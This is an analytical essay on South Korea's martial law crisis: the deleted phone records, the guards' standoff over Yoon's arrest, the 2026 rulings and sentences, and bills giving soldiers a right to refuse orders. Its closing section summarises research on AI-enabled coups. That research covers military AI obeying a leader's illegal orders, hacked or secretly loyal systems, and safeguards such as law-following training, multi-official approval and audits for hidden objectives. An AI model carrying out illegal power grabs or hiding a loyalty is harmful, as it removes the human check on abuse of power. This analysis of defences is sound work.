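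Kim Dae-kyung says he is the one who did not carry out the order. He testified that he considered it illegal because the records could be evidence, and because a server administrator should not remotely delete data from a user's phone. When he warned of legal problems, his chief told him, "I will take responsibility." Lee Jin-ha also testified that Kim Seong-hun had told him to delete the call records of the same three commanders: Kwak, Lee Jin-woo and Yeo In-hyung.

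In Kim Dae-kyung's account, the chief is Park, and the conversation took place on 6 December, the day before Yoon's calls to Kim Seong-hun. This is hard to reconcile with what other judges concluded about Park. The court that acquitted him in May 2026 of destroying evidence said that he had not gone along with Kim Seong-hun's request to delete the commanders' data, according to Financial News' *Former PSS chief Park Jong-jun acquitted in first trial* (2026). It also found that he had in effect refused Yoon's instruction to delete the data of people outside the agency, The Asia Business Daily reported. Park may have passed on a request on 6 December and dropped it when Kim Dae-kyung objected, or one of the witnesses may have confused Park with Kim Seong-hun. The accounts agree that the commanders' records survived.

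On 6 December Park approved a remote log-out that wiped other data from the secure phones of Yoon, intelligence official Hong Jang-won and Seoul police chief Kim Bong-sik. The trial court accepted that this was a security measure, because the media had shown Hong's phone screen with his user ID. Park had acted on his staff's suggestion after consulting the head of the intelligence service.

The Seoul High Court overturned Park's acquittal in October 2026 and sentenced him to a year in prison (Choi Yong-rak, *계엄 사흘 뒤 '비화폰 정보 삭제' 박종준 전 경호처장, 항소심 징역 1년*, 2026). It held that the data was evidence and that Park had accepted its destruction when he approved the log-out (Seoul Shinmun, *‘尹 비화폰 삭제’ 박종준 전 경호처장, 2심 징역 1년…무죄 뒤집혀*, 2026).

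The staff balked at deleting the commanders' records but proposed the log-out themselves. A leaked user ID gave them an ordinary technical reason for the log-out, and they may not have thought of it as destroying evidence. Deleting the commanders' records could not be explained that way, because all three were obviously going to be suspects.

### Why the guards did not form a second line

The size of the police force may have persuaded the guards not to resist on 15 January. If numbers alone had decided the outcome, the guards would probably have put up some resistance and lost. On 3 January they had to hold out for only a few hours against about 100 people, and the warrant was due to expire three days later. On 15 January they would have had to hold off 1,000 officers who were ready to stay for three days. Guards could see that this was hopeless even if their views of Yoon and the law had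 not changed.

The larger force also made the threat of prosecution more credible. A hundred investigators could not have arrested 200 guards on 3 January, whatever the CIO had said beforehand. By 15 January the police had enough officers and cells to do so. They had also questioned the head of the PSS and asked the agency to identify guards from video of the first attempt. Guards who had linked arms on 3 January already faced one possible charge, and the promise of leniency gave them a reason not to risk another.

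The guards' behavior best fits the explanation that they were afraid of being charged. By taking leave or staying in their standby quarters, they avoided trouble with both sides. Guards who had come to believe that the warrant was valid might have gone further and opened a gate or moved a bus. The police needed ladders and bolt cutters to get in, so few guards seem to have done that before the police arrived.

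Park's resignation probably helped the second attempt succeed. In October 2026, the High Court reduced his sentence for the obstruction, taking into account that his resignation had affected the later response, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘尹 체포방해’ 박종준 전 경호처장 항소심서 징역 4년→3년 감형* (2026). But the judges were looking for reasons for leniency and did not have to work out how large the effect was. The guards still had orders after Park left, because his replacement, Kim Seong-hun, was at least as determined to keep the investigators out. But they had just seen Park, who had stood in front of them on 3 January, resign on the day the police questioned him. Kim, whom some of his own managers wanted gone, could not protect them from the same treatment.

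There is less evidence that the guards changed their minds about the law. By 15 January they had more information, because a court had dismissed Yoon's objection, a judge had issued a second warrant, and a colleague had set out the legal argument on the PSS's internal network. But a court had also issued the first warrant, and the dispute over the phone records shows that some people in the PSS were thinking about legal limits a month before anyone blocked the road. Many guards may already have suspected what their colleague wrote, and learned from the post that others suspected it too.

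The guards' expectations of one another could have mattered more than the legal argument itself. Kim Dae-kyung could protect the phone records on his own, by not giving his staff an instruction, but blocking the arrest took many guards. If one guard had stayed indoors on 3 January, 199 others would still have been in the line. On 15 January, each guard had good reason to think that many others would stay indoors, and that if he went out, he would be one of a few whom the police could easily pick out and arrest. Kim Seong-hun could order them to form a line, but he could not assure any of them that the rest would turn up.

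## Were the guards bound to obey the court or their own chief?

The guards on the residence road on 3 January 2025 had conflicting instructions. A judge had authorised investigators to arrest Yoon and search his home, but Park Chong-jun, the head of the Presidential Security Service (PSS), wanted the investigators kept out. The guards also had a statutory duty to protect Yoon, even though he could no longer command anyone.

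The Seoul Western District Court's arrest warrant let the Corruption Investigation Office (CIO) hold Yoon for 48 hours, after which it would need another warrant, according to JURIST's *South Korea court issues arrest warrant for impeached President Yoon* (2024). The PSS first said it would treat the warrant according to due process, DW reported. By 5 January its chief, Park, was saying he could not cooperate because of the legal debate over the warrant. He asked people to stop calling his agency a private army and pointed out that it had guarded every president for 60 years, according to The Standard.

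There was a real legal debate over whether the warrant was valid, and therefore over whether Park was telling his guards to commit a crime or to keep out intruders.

### Yoon's case against the warrant

Yoon's lawyers first challenged the CIO's authority to investigate insurrection, which is not among the crimes listed in the law that created the agency. The law does list abuse of authority, and it allows the CIO to investigate a "related crime" that it discovers during an investigation, provided the same official committed it and the connection is direct. The CIO was investigating Yoon for abusing his authority by making police and soldiers block the Assembly, and it treated the insurrection as a related crime.

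Yoon's lawyers disputed both parts of this argument. Article 84 of the constitution protects a sitting president from prosecution for anything except insurrection or treason. They argued that this also ruled out investigating him for abuse of authority, which would leave the CIO with no listed crime to connect the insurrection to. They also said there was no evidence that the CIO had discovered the insurrection while investigating something else. This was probably their best point, because the complaint that the CIO accepted around 5 December accused Yoon of both crimes, so the agency knew about the alleged insurrection from the first day. The CIO was also using an offence with a maximum sentence of five years in prison to investigate one punishable by death or life imprisonment.

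Yoon's side next argued that the CIO had gone to the wrong court. On 15 January they petitioned the Seoul Central District Court, claiming that it had exclusive jurisdiction and that the warrant was therefore invalid, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon's Side Files Arrest Detention Review Petition*. Yoon Sang-hyun, a lawmaker from the president's party, had already accused the CIO of "judge shopping".

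The third argument concerned the residence. Article 110 of the Criminal Procedure Act bars searches of places requiring military secrecy without the consent of the person in charge, who may refuse only if the search would harm vital interests of the state. Article 111 protects official secrets in a similar way. Both articles cover searches and seizures, not arrests. But the investigators could hardly arrest Yoon without going in to find him, so they had also asked for a search warrant.

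### The judge's note

Lee Soon-hyung, the judge who issued the warrants, evidently anticipated this problem and wrote on them that the application of Articles 110 and 111 was "excepted". This meant Park could no longer keep investigators out by withholding his consent.

The note gave Yoon's side another argument. One legal expert quoted by ZUM News called such a warrant "unheard of". The expert said a judge may define where and how investigators search, but a judge who suspends parts of a statute is doing the legislature's work. Yoon's minister of government legislation also told an Assembly committee on 15 January that the exception was inappropriate, The Asia Business Daily reported.

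The criticism is fair if Lee meant to suspend the two articles. Parliament let the person in charge of the place decide whether to consent, and Lee would have taken that decision away before Park had made it. But Lee may only have meant that the articles did not cover this search, and judges have to interpret the statutes they apply. Lee's wording fits the first reading better.

Striking down the note would not have helped Park much, though. Article 110 would then have applied in full, but it would still have required him to show that letting the investigators in would harm the state.

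### The first rulings

Yoon's lawyers first asked the Constitutional Court to suspend the warrants, and on 2 January they also filed an objection at the Western District Court. According to JURIST's *South Korea court rejects ex-president Yoon’s objection to execution of arrest* (2025), they relied on Article 417 of the Criminal Procedure Act, which lets people challenge how prosecutors or police carry out detentions and seizures.

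Judge Ma Seong-young dismissed the objection on 5 January. He ruled that the lawyers could not use this procedure to contest the issuing of a warrant, and that Lee had acted within a judge's authority in writing the note. Yoon Gap-geun, one of the lawyers, replied that the dismissal did not necessarily make the warrant lawful, The Asia Business Daily reported. He was right, because Ma had answered the complaint about the note, but his ruling on procedure did not settle whether the CIO could investigate insurrection. Park could therefore still say, after the ruling, that a legal debate existed.

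Once in custody, Yoon repeated to the CIO that no court could review martial law, then refused to answer questions, according to JURIST's *South Korea investigators seek arrest warrant for impeached president* (2025). On 16 January the Central District Court rejected his petition for release. This weakened his argument about jurisdiction, at least in practice, because his lawyers had preferred that court. The Western District Court issued a longer detention warrant on 19 January.

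### The release order of March 2025

Yoon had more success on 7 March, when the Central District Court cancelled his detention, mainly because it found that prosecutors had charged him too late. They had ten days from the arrest to do so, not counting the time his file spent with the judge considering the longer detention. Courts had always measured that time in whole days, but the three judges measured it in hours and found that the file had been away for 33 hours and 7 minutes. That put the deadline at 09:07 on 26 January, and prosecutors did not file charges until 18:52 that day, according to 한국법률일보 (2025), a legal news site. Many lawyers complained that the court had abandoned settled practice for this one defendant.

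The judges added that they would have cancelled the detention even if the charges had been filed on time. Yoon's lawyers had argued again that the CIO had no power to investigate insurrection, and objected that the CIO and the prosecutors had divided the detention period between them without any legal basis. The judges said the statutes were unclear and the Supreme Court had never ruled on these questions. They did not say the lawyers were right, but said it was better to remove the doubt before continuing the trial. Otherwise, they said, a higher court might overturn a conviction, or another court might reopen the case many years later. They gave the example of Kim Jae-gyu, the intelligence chief who assassinated Park Chung-hee, whose case a court had recently agreed to retry.

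Legal experts quoted by Inquirer Plus (2025) said this did not vindicate Yoon, though it raised questions about the indictment. His supporters could still easily take it as a finding that the CIO had acted illegally. The judges' comments on the law mattered most for the guards, because they showed that two months after the standoff, an experienced criminal court could not say with confidence whether the CIO had been entitled to investigate.

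Two weeks later, a judge at the Western District Court refused to detain two of the PSS's leaders, Kim Seong-hun and Lee Kwang-woo. He said the charges were open to dispute and the men needed to be able to defend themselves, 한국법률일보 reported. He also saw little risk that they would flee or destroy evidence, so he might have refused even if he thought them guilty. Still, with Yoon and the men who had told the guards to resist now free, a guard who had stayed indoors on 15 January could not yet be sure he had made the right choice.

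### The judgments of 2026

The Seoul Central District Court gave the first full answer on 16 January 2026, when it sentenced Yoon to five years in prison for obstructing his arrest and for other offences. It held that Article 84 barred only prosecution, so the CIO could investigate. It also held that the Western District Court had jurisdiction because the residence was in Yongsan, the Seoul district where Yoon had also declared martial law. On Article 110, the judges reasoned that arresting a president already suspended from duty could not harm the vital interests of the state. They also rejected complaints that investigators had approached from outside the area named in the warrant and had filmed in a secret military area, Financial News reported.

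The reasoning about Article 110 depended on the Assembly having already impeached Yoon. It did not settle what would happen if investigators tried to arrest a president who was still running the country.

The Seoul High Court raised Yoon's sentence to seven years on 29 April after convicting him on further charges unrelated to the standoff, which concerned two ministers he had called too late to the cabinet meeting and a false statement to foreign reporters. According to The Asia Business Daily, the court again rejected his arguments about the warrant and found that on 3 January the guards had gone beyond passive defence and used collective force against the official carrying it out. It also found that Yoon had tacitly approved when, in the days before the second attempt, Kim Seong-hun and others had guards practise forming a human wall and patrol in a show of force. The presiding judge said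 that Yoon had instigated the obstruction even if he gave no specific orders, as Jung Min-ho reported in *Appeals court raises Yoon’s term to 7 years over obstruction of duty* (2026).

On 9 July the Supreme Court upheld the sentence, making this the first final judgment in any of Yoon's eight criminal cases, according to Kim Jeong-hwa's *Supreme Court finalizes a seven-year prison term for Yoon Suk-yeol* (2026). The court's summary, *대법원 2026. 7. 9. 선고 중요판결 요지* (2026), explains how the justices dealt with each objection.

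They began with the wording of Article 84, which mentions prosecution, meaning the bringing of charges, but not investigation. Because the immunity is an exception to equality before the law, they would not extend it to investigation. But they said investigators may look into a sitting president's other crimes only as far as this does not interfere with his work or his authority as head of state, for example by accepting complaints and preserving evidence.

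That gave the CIO its listed crime. On the insurrection, the justices held that the CIO may investigate a related crime that it learns of at any point from the start of an investigation to its end, even if it has not completed the formal paperwork. It therefore did not matter that the original complaint had named both crimes. The CIO would have acted improperly if it had opened the abuse of authority case only as a pretext for investigating the insurrection, but the justices saw no sign of that.

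This is a generous reading of the statute, because the requirement to discover the second crime while investigating the first has very little effect if a complaint can name both at once. The justices defended the rule on practical grounds, saying it spares investigators from splitting up closely connected cases and suspects from defending themselves twice. Yoon allegedly abused his authority by commanding the same soldiers and police who allegedly carried out the insurrection, so it would have been strange to investigate the two crimes separately.

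The justices were stricter with Park, ruling that he had improperly refused consent. They treated Article 110 as applying to the residence despite Judge Lee's note on the warrant, which their summary does not mention. They held that the person in charge of a place cannot refuse consent on personal judgement alone and must give specific, objective reasons to fear serious danger to national security, defence, diplomacy, the constitutional order or something comparable. Military convenience or a general wish for privacy is not enough. Park had given no such reasons, so the investigators had not broken the law by going ahead without his consent.

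This is a better basis than the trial court's because it does not depend on Yoon's suspension. In January 2025, Yoon's critics defended the note and his lawyers attacked it, but that argument now looks less important than it did then, because Park would have been in the wrong with or without the note.

After the Supreme Court's ruling, Yoon has no ordinary appeal left. His lawyers complained that the justices had decided an important case without sufficient review and promised a constitutional challenge, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

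### Choi Sang-mok's silence

Choi Sang-mok could have spared the guards most of this conflict between the court and their chief. As acting president, he held the authority over the PSS that Yoon had lost, and he also had authority over the police. The CIO was not under him, but it depended on the police to carry out the warrant.

On 1 January, two days before the first attempt to arrest Yoon, the CIO wrote to the acting president to ask for his cooperation. He did not respond, according to JURIST's *South Korea officials urge acting president to order security service*. The CIO made another request on 4 January, after the first attempt had failed, but he still gave the PSS no order.

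Choi had reasons to be careful. He had been in the job for a week, the Assembly had just removed his predecessor, and he would have had to order guards to give up the president in whose cabinet he served. He could also argue that judges should decide whether a warrant was valid. But a judge had already issued this one, and Choi could tell the guards to respect it until a court decided otherwise without taking a view on the CIO's powers.

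The acting president's silence favoured whoever was already holding the road. An order from him would have outranked Park's, and a guard could have stepped aside simply by obeying it. Without one, Park's instruction was the highest in force, and a guard who thought it unlawful had to disobey his own chief based only on his own opinion. The silence also left two groups of armed officials, both answerable to the acting president, to push against each other until one gave way.

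Park might have ignored an order from Choi too, since he had already ignored a court's warrant, but he would then have had much more trouble persuading 200 people to stand with him. As it was, Park could not claim that the acting president supported him, and the CIO appealed to the guards directly, with threats and promises that Choi could have made far more convincing.

### What a guard could have known on 3 January

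Some of the law was clear that morning. A court had issued the warrants, and no court had suspended them. The president's immunity did not cover insurrection, and Article 110 allowed Park to withhold consent only to protect vital state interests.

Park and Kim Seong-hun knew more than the guards did. The PSS's own legal officer had repeatedly told them there was "no basis to block the arrest warrant", and at the scene the CIO's investigators showed the original warrant and warned that blocking it was illegal. The court that tried the two men in July 2026 relied on this in finding that they had known they were breaking the law, as Choi Hye-rin reported in *‘Blocking the Arrest of Yoon Suk-yeol’ Presidential Security Service executives* (2026). A guard further down the road may have heard the investigators' warnings, but there is no sign that anyone told him of the legal officer's advice.

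That court also defined the guards' duty of protection as removing threats to a person's life and property, and held that the lawful execution of a warrant is not such a threat. When police sought to detain PSS leaders Kim Seong-hun and Lee Kwang-woo in March 2025, the accusations included abusing their authority under the law on presidential security. The charges against Yoon included inciting others to break that law, according to the Supreme Court Library of Korea's *Korean Supreme Court Reports* (2026).

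But the court's answer covers only a lawful warrant. On 3 January, it was still unsettled whether the CIO could investigate insurrection and whether it had gone to the right court. The Supreme Court did not finally reject Yoon's objections until 18 months later. The judges in Yoon's case first established that the investigators had acted lawfully, then convicted him of obstructing them. The guilt of a guard who linked arms with his colleagues could therefore depend on how judges later interpreted a clause in the CIO's founding law, which he had probably never seen.

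A guard could see, without predicting how the courts would view the warrant, that wrongly letting the investigators through would be easier to correct than wrongly blocking them. If he let them through and the warrant was void, Yoon could ask a judge to release him, as he did on the day of his arrest, and have an answer the next day. If the guard blocked a valid warrant, the investigators could only get another one and face him again.

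## What happened to the subordinates who obeyed and those who refused?

By December 2026, courts had given prison sentences to the national police chief, the leaders of the Presidential Security Service (PSS), and the heads of all four military commands that deployed personnel on the night of martial law. Three officers who had held back from carrying out orders received medals. Many others had obeyed slowly, only in part, or had followed one order but not another. Judges gave some of them credit for this, but mostly by shortening a long sentence.

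### The sentences so far

In February 2026 the court that sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment also convicted the defence minister and the police chiefs; Han Soo-hyun lists their sentences. On 21 September the same court sentenced five military commanders, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Most of these cases could still change on appeal.

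| Person | Convicted of | Latest sentence | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | Key role in insurrection | 30 years | On appeal |
| Roh Sang-won, retired general | Key role in insurrection | 18 years | On appeal |
| Han Duck-soo, prime minister | Key role in insurrection, false documents, perjury | 15 years (23 at first), now overturned | Back at the High Court |
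| Lee Sang-min, interior minister | Key role in insurrection, perjury | 9 years (7 at first) | Before the Supreme Court |
| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence | Key role in insurrection, perjury | 18 years | First-instance ruling |
| Lee Jin-woo, Capital Defense Command | Key role in insurrection | 15 years | First-instance ruling |
| Moon Sang-ho, Defense Intelligence Command | Key role in insurrection | 12 years | First-instance ruling |
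| Park An-su, martial law commander | Key role in insurrection | 10 years | First-instance ruling |
| Kwak Jong-geun, Special Warfare Command | Key role in insurrection | 9 years | First-instance ruling |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Insurrection, for sealing the Assembly | 12 years | On appeal |
| Kim Bong-sik, Seoul police chief | Insurrection, for sealing the Assembly | 10 years | On appeal |
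| Mok Hyun-tae, Assembly police guard | Insurrection, for sealing the Assembly | 3 years | On appeal |
| Park Chong-jun, head of the PSS | Obstructing Yoon's arrest | 3 years (4 at first) | High Court ruling |

Kim Yong-hyun and Yeo were also sentenced for the drone flights into North Korea. On 4 December 2026 the Seoul High Court cut Kim's sentence from 30 years to 23 and Yeo's from 15 to 10, Xinhua reported. Kim Yong-dae, who headed the Drone Operations Command when Kim Yong-hyun was minister, received a sentence of two and a half years, suspended for four, according to Choi Kyung-rim's *윤석열, ‘북한 무인기 작전’ 혐의 2심 징역 23년* (2026). He therefore avoids prison for now.

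Former prime minister Han Duck-soo's case has changed the most. The trial court called martial law a self-coup and sentenced him to 23 years in prison. The High Court cut this to 15 years, citing his 50 years of public service and the lack of evidence that he had helped plan martial law or led it, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court cuts ex-PM’s sentence to 15 years*. The High Court also acquitted him of the charge that he took part in the insurrection by failing to restrain Yoon at the cabinet meeting, although it said a prime minister had a duty to restrain the president.

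The Supreme Court overturned that judgment on 19 November because it did not accept that Han committed a crime by suggesting the cabinet meeting. But it held that he joined the insurrection after the declaration, when he pressed ministers to sign the decree and discussed sealing off institutions and cutting the media's power and water, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial* (2026). So the High Court will probably still send him to prison, perhaps for less time. The Democratic Party began pursuing the chief justice's impeachment on 20 November.

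On 9 July 2026 the Seoul Central District Court jailed Park Chong-jun and his deputy, Kim Seong-hun, for obstructing Yoon's arrest, Financial News reported. The court also jailed Lee Kwang-woo, the head of the bodyguards, according to the news agency Newspim. By August Park had dropped his claim of innocence and admitted all the charges, Edaily reported in *'尹 체포방해' 박종준, 2심서 무죄 주장 철회* (2026). In October the High Court cut his sentence by a year, partly because of his remorse. He also received a separate one-year sentence for wiping phone data.

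### Credit for holding back

The judges convicted all five commanders even though their troops had removed no members of the Assembly and Yeo's teams had arrested nobody. *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* (Choi Ki-cheol, 2026) describes how the judges weighed what each man had done.

The day before the declaration, Lee Jin-woo wrote a note about using a counter-terrorism unit to seal the Assembly. The court found that on the night of the declaration Yoon told him to have soldiers carry members out of the hall one by one, and that Lee passed on an order to remove them. In Lee's favour, the judges noted that he had told his troops to go unarmed and that they had used no direct force. But the judges attributed the lack of force to the passivity of field commanders and soldiers and to citizens' resistance, and said it did not remove his responsibility. One of those commanders, Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, told his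 men to wait before crossing the bridge to the Assembly, which made the outcome less serious for Lee but left him guilty of giving the order.

The judges gave Park An-su more credit because he had forbidden the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds, which they said had prevented greater harm. They did not find it proven that he had joined the planning or ordered the troops to the Assembly. They convicted him mainly for issuing the proclamation and asking Cho Ji-ho to close the Assembly.

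The judges thought that Kwak had played the leading part in sending the special forces and trying to stop the vote, yet they gave him the shortest sentence of the five. Choi reports that they did so partly because Kwak gave investigators a written statement early on and stuck to his account. The law that created the special counsel requires courts to reduce the sentences of people who help in this way. The other reason was that he was the only one of the five who did not deny that he had meant to take part.

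This gives Yoon's side another reason to call Kwak's testimony self-serving. But Kwak first described Yoon's order in December 2024, months before there was a special counsel, so he could not have been seeking that reduction then.

Yeo received the longest sentence because of his preparations. One of his memos covered the 14 arrests, detention sites and the election commission's servers, and the judges found that much of it matched what happened that night. They also convicted him of perjury for denying that he had ordered his officers to remove or copy the servers. That conviction supports the testimony of Jeong Seong-woo, the subordinate who took the order to the command's lawyers. The lawyers' objections and the investigators who waited do not seem to have helped Yeo.

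The judges concluded that Moon Sang-ho knew it was illegal to send his intelligence command to arrest and question election officials. They inferred this from the command's lack of power to investigate anyone in peacetime.

The prosecutors had asked for 30 years each for Yeo and Lee, 25 for Park, and 20 each for Kwak and Moon. Yeo and Moon got 60% of what was requested, Lee 50%, Kwak 45% and Park 40%. The comparison is rough because the prosecutors had presumably already considered how much each man had done. Still, it fits the judges' reasons, in that restraint and confession each seem to have reduced sentences by several years, though neither counted as a defence.

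The police sentences suggest something similar. Mok, who had quietly let some members into the Assembly, got three years, while the two chiefs above him got ten and twelve. His lower rank must explain part of the gap. Cho Ji-ho's lawyer says Cho ignored Yoon's demands to arrest members, but even if he did, he had also closed the Assembly gates to them.

Lee Sang-min was not spared either, although he passed on the order against the media in mild language. The appeal court added two years to his sentence. Hong Yeon-woo (2026) reports in *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나* that Lee's case is now before the Supreme Court, and so is that of the former justice minister, Park Sung-jae, who received 25 years at first instance in June.

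### The people lower down

In September, the judges said that soldiers mobilised by unlawful orders had suffered through investigations and trials over their suspected involvement, and held the commanders responsible for that too. The defence ministry had already dismissed Yeo and Lee Jin-woo from the army in December 2025.

Courts have also acquitted people close to the events, including the police investigator Yoon Seung-young. On 30 October 2026 a Seoul court acquitted two former generals accused of helping to plan martial law at a fast-food restaurant hours before the declaration, according to The Korea Herald's *Court acquits ex-generals accused of planning martial law at burger joint* (2026). A court of first instance also acquitted Choo Kyung-ho, who was floor leader of President Yoon's party that night and is now mayor of Daegu.

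Hong expects the remaining trials to depend on whether each defendant knew that the purpose was to subvert the constitution. That should help lower-ranking defendants, whose superiors had told them very little, more than those who kept carrying out orders after seeing what they were for.

Despite threats to prosecute any guard who blocked Yoon's arrest, the defendants in the trial that ended in July were the leaders of the Presidential Security Service, who had told their subordinates to block it. The agency apologised in November 2025 for its part in the standoff.

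The officers who had held back were rewarded. In autumn 2025 the government decorated Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who had refused the helicopters clearance, Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki, who had done as little as possible to carry out his order to remove lawmakers, and Cho Sung-hyun. Kim Moon-sang became a brigadier general in January 2026. By then the president was Lee Jae-myung, one of the first people on Yeo's arrest list. None of the officers could have counted on a medal, because if martial law had held, they might have faced the five-year minimum sentence for commanders who refuse their duty.

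Some officials who did nothing also got into legal trouble. The intelligence official Hong Jang-won later became a suspect. In August 2026 the Seoul High Court increased the prison term of his director, Cho Tae-yong, to two and a half years on charges linked to martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court increases ex-spy chief's sentence to 2 1/2 years* (2026).

### Rewriting the duty to obey

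On 25 November 2025 the government announced that it would remove civil servants' duty to obey, which dates from 1949. According to *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse* (Hwang, 2025), the amendment to Article 57 of the National Public Service Act would replace the requirement to "obey the official orders of their superiors" with one to work under their superiors' "guidance and supervision". Officials could object to an instruction, and refuse it if they had reasonable grounds to believe it was unlawful. Their agency could not discipline them or deny them promotion for doing so. The interior ministry proposed the same change for local officials.

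The defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, who also sits in the Assembly, had introduced a bill for soldiers with nine other members in September. It would amend three articles of the Framework Act on Military Status and Service:

- Article 24 would require commanders to give orders that comply with the constitution and the law.
- Article 25 would require soldiers to follow only "legitimate orders" and let them refuse a "clearly unlawful" one without harm to their careers.
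- Article 36 would forbid superiors to give orders that break the law or exceed their authority.

The ministry also wanted regular teaching on the constitution, and an official promised soldiers concrete examples of unlawful orders.

These drafts would give soldiers less protection than civil servants. They would protect a civil servant who refused an order for good reasons, even if he was wrong about the law, but would protect a soldier only if the order was clearly unlawful. The head of the fire service could probably have relied on the civil servants' rule if he had openly refused to cut off a newspaper's water. Kim Moon-sang could not easily have relied on the soldiers' rule, because a request to fly helicopters over Seoul is not clearly unlawful.

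The Supreme Court held in 1988 that nobody has to obey a plainly illegal order, so the right to refuse is not entirely new. The bill would add that rule to the provisions soldiers are taught to consult about their duties, and would protect those who refuse from damage to their careers as well as from prison. The career protection may matter more, since the military lawyer discharged after challenging the 2008 book ban waited until 2018 for the Supreme Court to side with him.

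Opposition members objected, and the ministry's position became more cautious. In February 2026 it sent the Assembly's defence committee a version that let soldiers raise objections when an order's legality was disputed. By June it was considering a procedure in which a soldier would first object, the order's legality would be assessed, and he could refuse only in specific cases, according to Asia News Network. The ministry was also considering a list of orders that soldiers could refuse, including those connected with an illegal declaration of martial law. A presidential decree would set out the details of the procedure. At that point, Article 25 still required soldiers to obey.

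An objection would have been little use on 3 December unless it suspended the order. If a battalion commander had to remove lawmakers while somebody studied whether the order was legal, the answer would have come too late. Suspending the order would have protected the vote, but a similar objection could also delay a lawful order in a war.

Who assesses the order also matters. Lee Sang-hyun, the special forces brigade commander, questioned the order, but he asked Kwak, who had just given it to him. An assessor outside the chain of command would be more useful, provided officers could reach him at midnight. Because the president issues presidential decrees, a president planning a self-coup could also try to weaken the procedure beforehand.

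A simpler problem with the list of refusable orders is that a soldier can refuse an order connected with an illegal declaration of martial law only if he already knows the declaration is illegal.

### Civilian control

The opposition worries that soldiers will abuse a right to refuse orders and disrupt the chain of command. This concern rests on the principle of civilian control, under which soldiers carry out the decisions of elected leaders even when they think those decisions are wrong. An officer who is allowed to decide which orders are legal has something close to a veto over the president, and can present a political objection as a legal one. South Koreans who remember General Chun Doo-hwan have reason to be wary of officers who think they know what is best for the country.

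Baek Sun-hee, an Assembly member from the small Rebuilding Korea Party, replies that she draws the opposite lesson from 3 December, that illegal orders can endanger both the state and the military. She wants to protect those who refuse such orders while keeping military discipline. This does not quite answer the objection. Everyone agrees that soldiers should not obey illegal orders, but they disagree about who decides that an order is illegal when there is no time to ask a court.

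The president is not the only civilian in charge, because the constitution lets the Assembly require him to end martial law. Soldiers who dragged its members out would have been helping one elected institution overpower another, while refusing would have left the decision with the civilians. The right in the bill is also only a right not to act, so it would not have helped Chun, who needed soldiers to follow him.

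The reply works less well for orders that do not set soldiers against another civilian institution. If a president sends troops to the border based on secret intelligence, a colonel who thinks the order is illegal probably knows less than the president, and his refusal could leave the border undefended. Even passive refusal can decide a political struggle, for instance if soldiers will not protect the Assembly from a mob. The word "clearly" in the draft is meant to exclude doubtful cases, and a soldier who refused a lawful order could still be prosecuted under the Military Criminal Act. He would have to be fairly sure an order was unlawful before refusing it. That is probably reasonable for an order to move troops, but it is a lot to ask of a sergeant who has just been told to break down a door.

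## What rules have been proposed for AI systems that receive such orders?

A sergeant at the door has to judge the order himself, in seconds. If an AI system did his job, its designers would have to decide beforehand which orders it should refuse, and the leaders who commanded it would have an interest in that decision.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers supply the force, civil servants carry out decisions and workers keep the economy running. A leader who wants to seize power illegally therefore needs many people to cooperate, and some may refuse. They consider this possibility of refusal a crucial check on power throughout history. AI systems that could replace these people, and were loyal to one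 person, would remove that check.

The paper assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. A coup by a robot army would also need robots that could fully replace soldiers, though not throughout the armed forces. A few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. The paper came out on 15 April 2025, eleven days after South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon, but its scenarios are invented. In one, a president at odds with the legislature hacks his own army's AI systems, disables some, uses the rest to impose martial law and disbands the legislature.

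### An army trained to obey both the law and the president

In the paper's main military scenario, military officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace human soldiers as tensions with a rival power rise. The head of state insists that the robots obey him because he is commander-in-chief, and everyone is under pressure to deploy them quickly. The developers train the system to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first if the two conflict. Nobody notices the omission as long as his orders are lawful. When he gives an illegal order that could help him stage a coup, the system will sometimes carry it out, even though nobody has hacked it.

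The scenario is believable because it doesn't require anyone to be planning a coup when the army buys the robots. The president already commands the armed forces. The generals are afraid of falling behind, and they may be reluctant to let a machine overrule an officer who insists his order is legal. According to Forethought, existing military AI only follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law.

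A rule that the law takes priority over orders would work only if the AI system could recognise when the two conflict, and a president who gives an illegal order will usually claim that it is legal.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to be trained to follow the law and control over them to be spread out. They argue that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders should either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need the approval of several high-ranking ones, possibly with a judge able to veto them. Armed forces should also develop their systems using AI from several independent projects, in case one developer has built in a secret loyalty to a particular person.

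To enforce the rules, they want independent groups to try to make the systems break them, and auditors to search the models and their training data for hidden objectives. They also want AI companies to keep and review records of how people use the systems, because someone preparing a coup might make many requests that look harmless individually.

Requiring several officials to approve an order gives little protection if the president appointed all of them. Every general Yoon's side told to send troops to the Assembly sent them. A judge's veto is probably a stronger safeguard, because a president usually has less control over who the judge is.

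### Three designs

An obedient system carries out any authenticated order from its chain of command. It checks who sent the order, but not whether that person had the right to give it. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe described an extreme version on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He calls AI agents "henchmen" if they are perfectly loyal to the person they work for and willing to break the law for him. An obedient military system could instead be designed to follow whoever holds an office, so it would stop obeying a president who lost his. But it would still carry out his illegal orders while he was in office.

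A law-checking system refuses orders that break legal rules its developers have given it or trained it to apply. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when breaking it would help the person they work for. They define AI agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts, and worry that such agents will increasingly be able to do things that would be illegal if a human did them.

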